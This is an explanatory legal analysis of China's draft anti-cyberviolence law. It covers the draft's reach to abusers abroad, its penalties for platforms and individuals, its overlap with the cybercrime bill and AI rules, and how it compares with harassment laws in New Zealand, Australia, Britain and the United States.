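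Most of the penalties that CMS does list, such as closing a website or revoking a business licence, work best against companies with operations in China. Even without special sanctions, the authorities already have some of these powers under other laws. The Cybersecurity Law allows them to have illegal information from abroad blocked, and China's immigration law allows officials to refuse a foreigner a visa or entry without giving a reason.

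### A foreign user who insults an athlete

If a man in Ohio sends a Chinese table tennis player threats every day for three months, his conduct is probably cyberviolence, and Article 3 would apply because she lives in China. A single insult after a match is not cyberviolence on its own.

If the sender uses a Chinese app, the platform can delete his messages and close his account, whatever his nationality. If he uses an American app without an office in China, the quickest remedy is probably to complain under the app's own rules. Blocking the app might change nothing, because China already blocks many large foreign social networks, and it would not stop messages from reaching the player while she is competing abroad.

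She could also seek an injunction or damages in a Chinese court, but delivering the court papers to Ohio could take months, and an American court might refuse to enforce the judgment. Under a 2010 federal law, American courts cannot enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law. American law protects threats much less than insults, so evidence of threats would give her a better chance of getting help from the American police.

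International police cooperation would help only in the more serious cases. China signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime in October 2025, and CMS presented the cybercrime bill as a further step towards international cooperation. For crimes that the convention does not define, countries must help each other collect electronic evidence only if the maximum sentence is at least four years. Insult and defamation carry at most three years in China, so they do not qualify. The most serious cases of infringing personal information carry up to seven years, so a large doxxing operation could qualify.

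The man would face a much greater risk if he travelled to China, where police could question him and the player could bring a private prosecution. He might also lose money if he had a bank account there and a Chinese court ordered him to pay damages.

### A Chinese critic abroad

Suppose a Chinese citizen in Melbourne posts videos accusing a provincial official of taking bribes. Thousands of people in China share them, and some add insults. The critic is an overseas individual and the official is within China, so Article 3 could apply if the videos count as cyberviolence.

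Truthful, civil videos should not count, but the official could still argue that they "provoke antagonism" or that the critic incited the insults.

Inside China, platforms could delete the videos and restrict the accounts of the people who shared them. Those people would fall under Article 3's first paragraph, so they would face more immediate pressure than the critic. Chinese police could not act in Melbourne, but they could open a case and question him when he came home to see his parents. Article 3 gives the police no power over his parents. Still, Chinese police have pressured the relatives of other activists abroad, and an open cyberviolence case would give them another pretext to visit his parents.

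A request to Australia for help would probably fail. The UN convention allows a country to refuse assistance if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

The cybercrime bill would be more dangerous for this critic. Officials could call the bribery accusation false information that harms the public interest, then use Article 55 to freeze an apartment he owned in China. If he returned and a court convicted him of a cross-border offence under the bill's third chapter, Article 56 would let the police stop him from leaving China for six months to three years after he served his sentence.

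### A foreign AI service

In the third case, a man in Wuhan uses a foreign image generator to make fake nude pictures of a colleague and posts them in several Chinese chat groups. He acted in China, so the draft would apply to him in full, and the platform would have to remove the pictures and try to trace them.

The AI company's position is less clear. It did not aim anything at the colleague, and users can get round regional limits, so it may not offer its service in China at all. Article 32 bans knowingly helping with cyberviolence, but the company probably did not know what this customer was doing. The second paragraph of Article 3 does not mention overseas helpers, whereas the equivalent paragraph of the fraud law covers people abroad who supply products or services for fraud against targets in China. This makes it harder to argue that Article 3 reaches a company abroad that only supplied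 a tool.

China could ask the company for the account records, but Article 25's duty to cooperate would be hard to enforce against a business with no staff or assets in the country. A formal request through the company's own government might work if the pictures also broke the law there. The CAC could have the service blocked under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which cover foreign services that break Chinese law while serving users in China. Blocking might make the tool harder for others in China to use, but it would not identify the man in Wuhan or remove pictures already circulating.

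The cybercrime bill deals with AI companies more directly. It would require them to detect and block the use of their services for rumours, insults and defamation (Article 40), and to keep records of illegal use and report it to the authorities (Article 42). These duties could apply to the image generator because Article 2 covers foreign companies with users in China. Under Article 53, the CAC could block the generator for supporting cybercrime, even if the company did not know about the crime. None of these measures would work if the man had used a model downloaded to his own computer.

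### Protecting victims and pressure on critics

Without Article 3, which covers abuse from abroad, the organisers of an attack could move to another country, run it through foreign accounts and leave only their followers in China to face the law. Stolen personal data can also come from abroad, which is where Baidu said its vice-president's daughter got the details she posted. The police ministry gave a similar reason for the cybercrime bill, explaining that cybercrime crosses borders and that the law needed to deal with it at the source.

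The published criticism of China's reach abroad mostly concerns that bill. Human Rights Watch called the bill's reach "abusive" and objected to its asset freezes, entry bans and coverage of citizens abroad. NPC Observer noted that other commentators feared it would extend "long-arm jurisdiction" to conduct overseas. Zhou and CMS discussed Article 3 of the anti-cyberviolence draft as a compliance risk for businesses, but neither considered what it might mean for critics abroad.

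Only part of Human Rights Watch's criticism applies to the anti-cyberviolence draft. The draft's Article 3 covers only abuse aimed at China, and the draft appears to have none of the bill's special sanctions. But the bill's Article 55 applies only to false information, while true statements can count as "provoking antagonism" under the draft. A student in Melbourne who plans to go home to China for the Lunar New Year might therefore decide not to criticise an official, even if she can prove what she would say.

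If both texts became law, officials could use whichever suited the case, or both. A rumour about a mayor could count as cyberviolence under one and as harmful false information under the other. An exception for honest criticism in Article 2 would protect critics abroad from the cyberviolence charge, and Chinese authorities could still pursue stalkers and doxxing groups abroad.

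## Penalties for platforms and individuals

A platform based in China can't avoid a fine as easily as an abuser overseas. The draft's penalties depend on who broke the rules and how much harm followed. Yicai and CMS reported the main ones, and the written warning comes from Article 40:

| Who | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Breaching its duties | Warning, confiscation of illegal gains, or a fine of up to 2 million yuan |
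| Platform | A breach with especially serious consequences | Fine of up to 10 million yuan, possibly with suspension of business, closure of the site or app, or loss of permits or the business licence |
| Directly responsible staff | The most serious breaches by their platform | Fine of up to 1 million yuan |
| Operator of an influential account | Breaching the rules for such accounts | Measures from a warning to closure and a ban on re-registration, possibly with a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 yuan |
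| Organisers, inciters and helpers | Their part in the cyberviolence | Heavier punishment than ordinary participants |
| Abusers whom the police do not punish | Minor cyberviolence | Written warning |

It is unclear what counts as "especially serious consequences", though a victim's suicide probably would. Two platforms could each ignore a similar complaint for two days and face very different fines if one victim recovered and the other died. Chinese law often punishes worse outcomes more heavily, but a platform can't know in advance which victim is in the most danger. Yin Bo, the law professor whom Yicai interviewed, wants clearer criteria for "serious circumstances".

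The fine for staff may affect daily decisions more than the fine for the company. A head of moderation who could personally owe 1 million yuan has a strong reason to delete a borderline post, and neither Yicai nor CMS mentions a penalty for deleting lawful ones.

### Organisers, helpers and the crowd

Organisers, inciters and helpers may face only modestly heavier punishment. The CAC's summary, as published by TMTPost, uses the term *congzhong*, which normally means a penalty near the top of the existing range rather than above it. For insult or defamation that falls short of a crime, the police can impose at most ten days' detention and a fine of 1,000 yuan. Someone who incited a thousand people to insult a stranger might therefore get ten days' detention instead of five.

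Abuse of minors, disabled people and other vulnerable groups would also bring heavier punishment, according to CCTV. Li Huaisheng, the internet law scholar, told the broadcaster that helpers could be liable as accomplices, and that participants in cyberviolence might lose the right to register new accounts or work in related internet services. Such a ban could cost a full-time livestreamer far more than a 1,000 yuan fine.

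Li Huaisheng thought that targeting the "critical few" who start attacks would end the assumption that the law cannot punish a crowd. Yin, however, told Yicai that the draft still did not deal adequately with large numbers of participants. Li Bencan also wanted criminal law to concentrate on organisers, and argued that for anyone who starts, organises or incites an attack, committing the offence online should be enough to make it "serious", a condition for criminal punishment. That would make organisers easier to convict without criminalising every rude comment.

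### How the penalties combine

Suppose a blogger with 2 million followers falsely claims that a nurse had an affair with a patient, and urges his followers to complain to her hospital. The nurse reports the posts, but the platform leaves them up for a week.

The CAC could fine the blogger and have his account closed, and the police could detain him. If the case appeared to be criminal, Article 38 of the draft would require the authorities to transfer it promptly for prosecution. If the blogger did not need criminal punishment but still deserved an administrative penalty, the judicial authorities would have to send the case back. Without this rule, the case could end when prosecutors dropped it, even though the police or the CAC could still have acted.

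Other Chinese laws limit how far these penalties can be combined. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the authorities may not fine someone twice for the same act. If the act breaks several laws, they apply the one with the highest fine. If a court later convicts the person for the same conduct, days spent in police detention count towards the sentence, and an administrative fine counts towards any criminal fine.

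The nurse can still claim damages separately from these penalties. Administrative fines go to the state, so she would receive nothing from even a 10 million yuan penalty. If the blogger can't pay everything he owes, the Civil Code requires him to pay her damages before the fines.

The platform could face an administrative fine and a civil claim for the same week of inaction. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because the crime of refusing to perform network security duties normally applies only if the platform disobeyed an official order to correct the problem. The 2023 draft judicial guidance applied this crime to platforms that left abuse online to attract traffic, according to Xinmin Weekly. The refusal also had to have serious results, such as illegal posts spreading widely. If the platform had ignored only the nurse's complaint, it would not have committed this crime.

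### Joint liability under Article 54

Under Article 54, a platform that knew or should have known of a user's cyberviolence and did not act would be jointly and severally liable with the user, Zhou explained for Conventus Law. The nurse could therefore claim the full amount from either the blogger or the platform. If a court awarded her 30,000 yuan, the platform might have to pay all of it and then try to recover the blogger's share from him.

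Article 1197 of the Civil Code already contains almost the same rule, so Article 54 would mostly confirm that the existing rule covers cyberviolence. An older law, in force from 2010, applied only if the platform "knew", and the Civil Code added "should have known" in 2021.

A victim would probably still have to prove the other parts of an ordinary claim. Li Yiyi (2025), in *《民法典》第1194条(网络侵权的一般规定)评注*, a commentary on the Civil Code's general rule for online wrongs, lists six conditions for damages:

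- the defendant is a user or a provider of network services;
- the defendant used a network to commit the wrong;
- the conduct infringed someone's civil rights;
- the defendant was at fault;
- the victim suffered damage;
- the conduct caused the damage.

A victim can ask a court to stop or prevent the infringement, for instance by ordering a post's removal, without proving fault or damage.

In many cases, the parties would dispute what the platform "should have known". Under a 2014 judicial interpretation, which the Supreme People's Court revised in 2020, courts consider whether the platform recommended or ranked the content, how obvious the infringement was, how many people viewed the content and what the platform could technically have done. A false story at the top of a trending list is therefore much stronger evidence against the platform than the same story in a private group of 20 people.

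Article 13 could make this test stricter. A platform whose early-warning model flagged the attack on the nurse could hardly deny knowing about it. If the model missed the attack, the nurse could argue that an adequate model would have caught it. But detectors miss a great deal of abuse, and a court that treated every miss as negligence would make platforms liable for their users' conduct even when they had taken reasonable care. Li Bencan sensibly proposed that platforms be criminally liable for failing to act only when action was necessary, possible and reasonable to expect. One of his reasons, freedom of speech, also applies to civil claims.

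Victims would also need evidence of what the platform knew, and most of it, including model alerts and moderators' notes, is in the platform's own records. Article 54 would help them much more if judges could order platforms to hand over the alerts and complaints about a particular attack.

Joint liability alone would probably not change a large platform's behaviour, because Chinese courts tend to award small sums for online abuse. A platform that owed 3,000 yuan to each of 1,000 victims would pay 3 million yuan in total, less than a third of the highest administrative fine.

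### Whether 10 million yuan is enough

The highest fine, 10 million yuan, is worth about $1.5 million, according to Wang and Woo. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had revenue of about 660 billion yuan in 2024, or 10 million yuan roughly every eight minutes. Weibo had revenue of about 12 billion yuan that year, or 10 million yuan about every seven hours.

The maximum fine is still much higher than the CAC previously proposed for cyberviolence. Its 2023 draft regulation would have fined platforms 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for delays that seriously harmed people's lives or health, according to China Daily.

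The draft's maximum fine is no higher than the one in the current Cybersecurity Law. That law's maximum was 1 million yuan in 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The amended *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) raised it to 10 million yuan, including for platforms that fail to stop prohibited information. Since the authorities can't fine a platform twice for the same act, the draft would often leave the largest possible fine unchanged. It would still allow fines for breaches specific to cyberviolence, such as failing to offer an evidence tool.

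The table compares the draft's cap on fines with those in other laws and shows the largest fine each would allow for a company with annual revenue of 660 billion yuan. The comparison is only illustrative because the laws define revenue differently and punish different conduct.

| Law or bill | Highest fine for a company | At 660 billion yuan in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-cyberviolence draft | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
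| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Data Security Law, for serious consequences | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Cybercrime bill | 5 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | 33 billion yuan |
| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | About 40 billion yuan |
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Up to 66 billion yuan |

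The figure for the cybercrime bill comes from Human Rights Watch's *China cybercrime bill entrenches censorship surveillance* (2026). According to the same source, the bill allows 15 days' detention for serious violations.

China has used a percentage-based ceiling before. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, more than 4% of its 2021 revenue, for breaking data and network security laws. It also fined the chairman and the president 1 million yuan each, which is the draft's maximum for responsible staff.

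Two months later, the CAC proposed adding similar fines to the Cybersecurity Law, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for certain breaches. The lawyers Duan, Cai and Jin explained that the proposal was partly meant to coordinate the law with newer ones, including the Personal Information Protection Law. The proposal never became law. The CAC consulted on a new version in March 2025, and the NPCSC passed the amendment that October, according to NPC Observer. The lower maximum fine in the anti-cyberviolence draft therefore follows a choice the legislature made less than a year earlier.

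Yin would like fines to be linked to a platform's revenue instead, which he said would deter large platforms more effectively. He is right that a fixed amount affects platforms unevenly. A fine of 2 million yuan would take 40% of the yearly revenue of a hobby forum that earns 5 million yuan, but would be negligible for Tencent.

A platform facing a fine of several billion yuan might delete almost anything that could be abusive. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by reserving revenue-based fines for failures of the whole system, such as having no working complaint channel or repeatedly ignoring appeals. A platform that misjudged one heated thread would face only the fixed fines.

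### Suspension and closure

Suspension could cost a large company far more than a fine. Losing all its revenue for one day in 2024 would have cost Weibo about 33 million yuan, more than three times the draft's highest fine. A longer shutdown would also give users time to move to a rival.

Chinese regulators have closed a popular app before. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, to shut down its joke-sharing app Neihan Duanzi permanently because of vulgar content. The app had tens of millions of users. ByteDance survived because it had other products, but a company with only one app might not survive such an order.

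The threat of a shutdown is less believable for WeChat, which more than a billion people use to talk to relatives, pay for groceries and book medical appointments. Closing it to punish a failure to stop abuse would hurt far more people than the abuse did. It would also silence every lawful user, so it would restrict free expression much more than a fine does.

Suspending one feature is more practical. In June 2020 the CAC had Weibo suspend its trending list for a week, after accusing the company of interfering with online discussion and spreading illegal information. A similar measure could suit a platform whose trending list or recommendations had amplified an attack, because users could still post and message each other. But a trending list also draws attention to official misconduct, so the regulator should have to give reasons and set an end date.

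Under existing law, a platform could ask for a hearing before the authorities impose a large fine or revoke a licence, and it could challenge the final decision in court.

### How the regulator has punished platforms

The CAC's record with Weibo suggests that frequent small fines have a limited effect. Between January and November 2021, the Beijing internet regulator, under the CAC's direction, took 44 actions against the company and fined it a total of 14.3 million yuan, an average of 325,000 yuan per action. In December the regulator fined Weibo another 3 million yuan for repeatedly allowing prohibited information to appear. The draft's higher ceiling would allow larger fines, but Weibo's fines for 2021 already totalled more than 10 million yuan and had not stopped the violations.

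More recent penalties have not always involved money. In September 2025 the CAC announced action against Xiaohongshu, Weibo, Kuaishou, Toutiao and the browser company UC over harmful content in their trending lists. It faulted Xiaohongshu, for example, for promoting trivial news about celebrities. The regulators summoned the companies, warned them, and ordered them to correct the problems by a deadline and deal strictly with the staff responsible. The announcements did not mention fines.

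Warnings like these can still work, because a Chinese platform needs the regulator's goodwill in many matters beyond a single case. But they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a penalty matched the breach. The CAC could fix this by publishing each decision under the new law, including the breach, the harm, the amount of any fine and the reasons for it.

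## How the draft compares with existing Chinese rules and laws abroad

Since 2022, the CAC has issued a series of rules on how platforms should handle cyberviolence, each with somewhat higher legal rank than the last. Much of the draft comes from those earlier rules.

### From the 2022 notice to the 2024 Provisions

The CAC issued its notice on strengthening the governance of cyberviolence on 4 November 2022 (Digital Policy Alert, *Implemented Notice on Effectively Strengthening the Governance of Cyber Violence*). Cao (2022) reported in *Tougher action urged against online bullying* that the notice came soon after the death of a teacher surnamed Liu in Henan. Intruders had disrupted her online classes. In the notice, the CAC told platforms to set up early-warning systems, answer users' reports faster, help users keep strangers away from their posts and punish abusers more severely.

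A notice like this ranks below a departmental regulation and can't create new penalties, so a platform that ignored it risked a fine only if it had also broken another rule.

In July 2023 the CAC published a draft regulation, which had no legal force. According to China Daily's *Cyberbullying regulation on the way* (2023), it defined cyberviolence information as illegal and harmful content aimed at individuals, including insults, slander, invasions of privacy and "malicious speculation". Forum administrators would have had to supervise what people posted. The newspaper welcomed the draft as "meaningful, if not overdue" and wanted harsher punishment for people who profit from abuse.

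The final version, the 2024 Provisions, is a departmental regulation. The CAC issued it in June 2024 with the police, culture and broadcasting authorities, and it took effect on 1 August (Xinhua, *China's cyber abuse regulation to take effect in August*, 2024). Its 34 articles require platforms to stop transmitting cyberviolence information immediately and report serious cases to the police (Cao, *New regulation requires internet service providers to take urgent measures against cyberbullying*, 2024). The definition no longer includes "malicious speculation", which was a sensible cut because people often speculate about public scandals before the facts are known.

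The Provisions can impose only small fines of their own. Where no law or State Council regulation sets a penalty, a platform can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers people's lives or health and has serious consequences. Those are the highest fines the State Council generally lets ministries set in their own rules. To set a higher fine specifically for cyberviolence, the CAC needs a law or a State Council regulation.

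### What the draft repeats and what it adds

In the table below, "repeated" means another statute already imposes the duty. "Raised" means the duty would move from the 2024 Provisions into a statute, and "new" means neither the 2024 Provisions nor another statute contains it.

| Subject | 2024 Provisions | The draft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Abusive content published in a concentrated way against individuals | Concentrated or sustained conduct against individuals or organisations | Raised and widened |
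| Identity | Real identity required; fresh checks on abnormal accounts | The same, naming the national identity service as one method | Real-name duty repeated; fresh checks raised |
| Detection | Feature database, case library and early-warning model | The same, plus risk labels and a ban on recommending risky content | Mostly raised |
| AI | A tool for detecting abuse | Also duties to label, trace and report AI-made abuse | Labels already required by regulation; the other duties new |
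| Removal | Stop transmission immediately, delete or block, keep records and report | Nearly the same | Raised |
| Large platforms | No separate class; all platforms report on their work | Rapid response, risk assessments and a dedicated annual report | New class |
| Courts | No court procedures | Injunctions and help with private prosecutions | Partly repeated from existing statutes |
| Reach abroad | Governance of cyberviolence information within China | Also overseas attackers who target China | New |
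| Fines | Up to 200,000 yuan where no higher rule applies | Up to 10 million yuan | New ceiling for cyberviolence |

Large platforms have had to build the kind of detection systems the draft calls for since August 2024. Cao (2024), in *Regulation to target online insults, rumors*, reported that experts saw better early warning as an aim of the Provisions. Putting these duties in a statute would make them harder for the CAC to change and would support larger fines, but it would not make the detectors more accurate.

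The definition changes more. The Provisions protect only individuals, so a company or a county government can't use them to complain about posts attacking it. The draft also protects organizations and adds "provoking antagonism" to the definition. It drops the Provisions' reference to accusations and mockery that affect a person's physical or mental health. A thousand mild jokes about a woman's weight would fit that wording well. Under the draft, a platform would have to treat them as insults or discrimination, or use the catch-all clause.

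Some of the Provisions' rules are more useful to victims than the draft's. The Provisions require platforms to let users accept private messages only from friends or refuse them all, and encourage keyword filters, according to Xinhua's *China to enforce cyber abuse regulations* (2024). Article 14 of the draft requires tools for blocking strangers but does not mention these message settings or keyword filters. The Provisions would stay in force after the law passed unless the CAC repealed them, so the CAC should keep these details when it revises the Provisions.

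### The AI and internet rules of 2025 and 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, governs network security and requires operators to stop transmitting content that other laws prohibit. It overlaps with the draft on real-name rules, content removal and fines. Its article on AI supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethics rules and risk monitoring. That article is too general to establish what a platform must do about a face-swapped video, so the draft's AI duties would not duplicate it.

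The measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, two weeks before the CAC published the draft. They cover companion chatbots and similar products that imitate a person's personality or way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, as Kenneth Zhou explained for Conventus Law. They don't cover customer-service bots and work assistants that don't offer such interaction. Providers must label AI content and remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. Providers with at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users need a security assessment before launch.

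These measures address abuse by chatbots themselves, which the draft probably doesn't cover. If a companion chatbot spends weeks telling a user that he is worthless, no person is attacking him, and Article 2 of the draft does not state whether a program's output can be cyberviolence. The consultation version of the measures, published in December 2025, would have barred services from harming users' dignity or mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation.

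Both sets of rules could apply if a pupil built a chatbot that imitated a classmate and shared it so that others could mock her. They might also conflict, because the measures require providers to let users delete their chat history, while the draft is meant to improve tracing. If the pupil deleted his conversations with the bot, the provider would need to know whether it could still keep a record for investigators. The CAC could settle this by letting providers keep records for a short period once someone has complained.

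The CAC's draft rules on digital humans cover virtual figures that simulate human appearance and may also have a voice, behaviour or personality. The consultation opened in April 2026 and closed on 6 May, according to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. The rules would require providers and users to monitor security risks and keep logs. They also cover labels, minors and personality rights. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people would have to file their algorithms and pass a security assessment.

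If someone made an animated presenter with a teacher's face and had it confess to things she never did, the digital-human rules would concern the use of her face and the service that produced the figure. The cyberviolence draft would apply once people used the video in a concentrated or sustained attack. The logs could help investigators find the video's creator.

### The cybercrime bill and the two lead agencies

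The Ministry of Public Security's cybercrime bill overlaps most with the draft. It covers the wider business of online crime, including SIM cards, bank accounts, fake traffic and hacking tools, but several articles deal directly with abuse. The bill uses the term *wangluo baoli* without defining it.

Article 48 of the bill would let provincial or national authorities, including the police and the CAC, issue a "network protection order" for a victim of cyberviolence. Platforms would then have to deal with the incident and block the spread of the abuse. This could be faster than the court injunction in Article 37 of the draft, and the victim would not have to show that a platform had failed in its duties. But the bill does not explain how a victim applies, how soon officials must decide or how someone whose posts are removed can object. Only provincial or national authorities could issue an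 order, whereas an ordinary victim would normally start at the local police station.

Both the bill and the draft would let police give abusers a written warning. Under the bill, police at city level or above could order someone to stop, whether or not they also punished that person. The draft's warning is for cases in which police impose no punishment, and the draft does not specify the level of the police office. A county police bureau could therefore issue the draft's warning but not the bill's.

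The bill gives children stronger protection in one respect. Article 50 bans online threats, insults and defamation that amount to bullying of a minor, even if the abuse is not concentrated or sustained, so a single vicious post about a 12-year-old might qualify. The fine is up to 200,000 yuan. In serious cases it can rise to 500,000 yuan or ten times the illegal gains, and the offender may also be detained for up to 15 days. Fines this large make sense for an adult who runs a gossip account, but would be very harsh on the family of a child who bullies another child.

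The bill expressly covers AI generation services, but it is unclear whether the draft does. Article 41 of the bill would also require online information services and phone makers to look for unlabelled AI content and either label it or take other action, such as removing it. A platform could therefore have to trace a fake video under the draft and label it under the bill.

The draft should copy the safeguard in Article 5 of the bill, which requires companies to carry out duties that match their type of service, size and capacity. The detection duties in Article 13 of the draft are not adjusted in this way. However, the bill is more intrusive on access to data. Its Article 51 would require network operators to provide technical interfaces and decryption to police and state security officers investigating crimes or protecting national security. The draft requires only "necessary" support and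 assistance.

The draft would make the CAC the lead agency, whereas Article 4 of the bill puts the police ministry in charge of work against cybercrime and requires the CAC to cooperate closely with it.

The police could lead on crimes and the CAC on everything else. The bill defines cybercrime in terms of crimes, which supports this division, but its protection orders and warnings also cover cyberviolence that may not be criminal. If 500 rented accounts attacked a nurse, the platform might have to report to the CAC under the draft and to the police under the bill. The agencies could then give it conflicting instructions, such as to delete the posts at once and to leave them up while officers identified the organiser. A shared reporting channel and a rule that platforms must copy evidence before deleting anything would prevent most of these conflicts. The NPCSC could also move all the articles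 on cyberviolence into one of the two laws.

### Is it the world's first law against online harassment?

Zhu Wei told Du that the draft was the world's first comprehensive law specifically aimed at combating online harassment. Experts quoted by Cao called it China's first dedicated law on the subject, and Caixin called it Beijing's most comprehensive effort to curb online harassment. These narrower claims are easier to defend, because New Zealand passed a law specifically about online abuse in 2015.

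Under New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act, a victim first complains to Netsafe, an approved agency, which tries to settle the matter. If that fails, a court can order someone to remove a post, correct it, apologise, or tell the court who wrote an anonymous post. The Act also makes it a crime to post something with intent to cause serious emotional distress, if the post does cause it and would have caused it to an ordinary reasonable person in the victim's position. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

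Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, which covers more than harassment, includes a scheme for adult cyber abuse. The regulator, eSafety, can order material removed if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that it was probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular adult, and would find it menacing, harassing or offensive. The victim must normally complain to the platform first and wait 48 hours. The scheme received 2,033 complaints between 23 January and 31 October 2022, almost two-thirds from women, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New training to block, mute and report online hate directed at women*. Reputational harm featured in 407 reports, although the scheme is not meant for purely reputational damage. By contrast, reputation is the first right that China's draft lists.

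Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is broader still, covering illegal content such as terrorism and fraud as well as harassment. The United States' TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in 2025, is much narrower. It criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them on request.

| Law | Whom it protects from abuse | AI content | Removal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
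| China's draft | Individuals and organisations | Duties to label, trace and report | "Immediately" after the platform finds it |
| New Zealand, 2015 | Individuals | No separate rules in the 2015 act; general rules can cover fakes | 48-hour steps for hosts that want legal protection |
| Australia, 2021 | Particular adults and children | Intimate-image rules include altered pictures | Usually 24 hours after an official notice |
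| Britain, 2023 | Users facing illegal content, and children facing harmful content | Same duties as for other posts; sharing fake intimate images is a crime | "Swiftly" once the platform knows; no fixed hours in the 2023 act |
| United States, 2025 | People shown in intimate images | Expressly includes realistic AI fakes | 48 hours after a valid request |

In New Zealand, a host that receives a complaint has 48 hours to contact the author, who then has 48 hours to reply. If the author refuses to remove the post, the host can leave it up without losing its legal protection, and the victim can go to court. This protects honest critics better than Article 18 of China's draft, which doesn't give the author a chance to respond before removal. However, New Zealand's process is too slow for a leaked home address or a fake nude. The American act is faster for intimate images but provides no counter-notice,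 so someone could get a lawful picture removed with a false complaint.

Zhu's claim is therefore wrong if it means that no country had a dedicated law before. It is more plausible if "comprehensive" means that one statute covers prevention, platforms, police, schools and courts. None of the four foreign acts covers all five for online harassment alone, and none requires platforms to build an early-warning model for pile-ons. If 300 strangers each posted one cruel joke about a woman's appearance, the American act would not apply, and the Australian regulator would probably have to judge each joke separately. China's draft is at least meant to deal with the pile-on as a whole, but it is still a proposal, while the four foreign acts are in force.

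A cyberbullying law can also fail because it is too broad. The Canadian province of Nova Scotia passed a Cyber-safety Act in 2013 that defined cyberbullying to include electronic messages that someone should have expected to cause distress or harm another person's reputation, even if the message was true and its author meant no harm. In 2015 a court struck down the whole act, partly because it restricted too much lawful expression, and the province passed a narrower replacement in 2017. Chinese courts cannot strike down a national statute, so China's legislators would have to correct an overbroad definition themselves, preferably before they vote.
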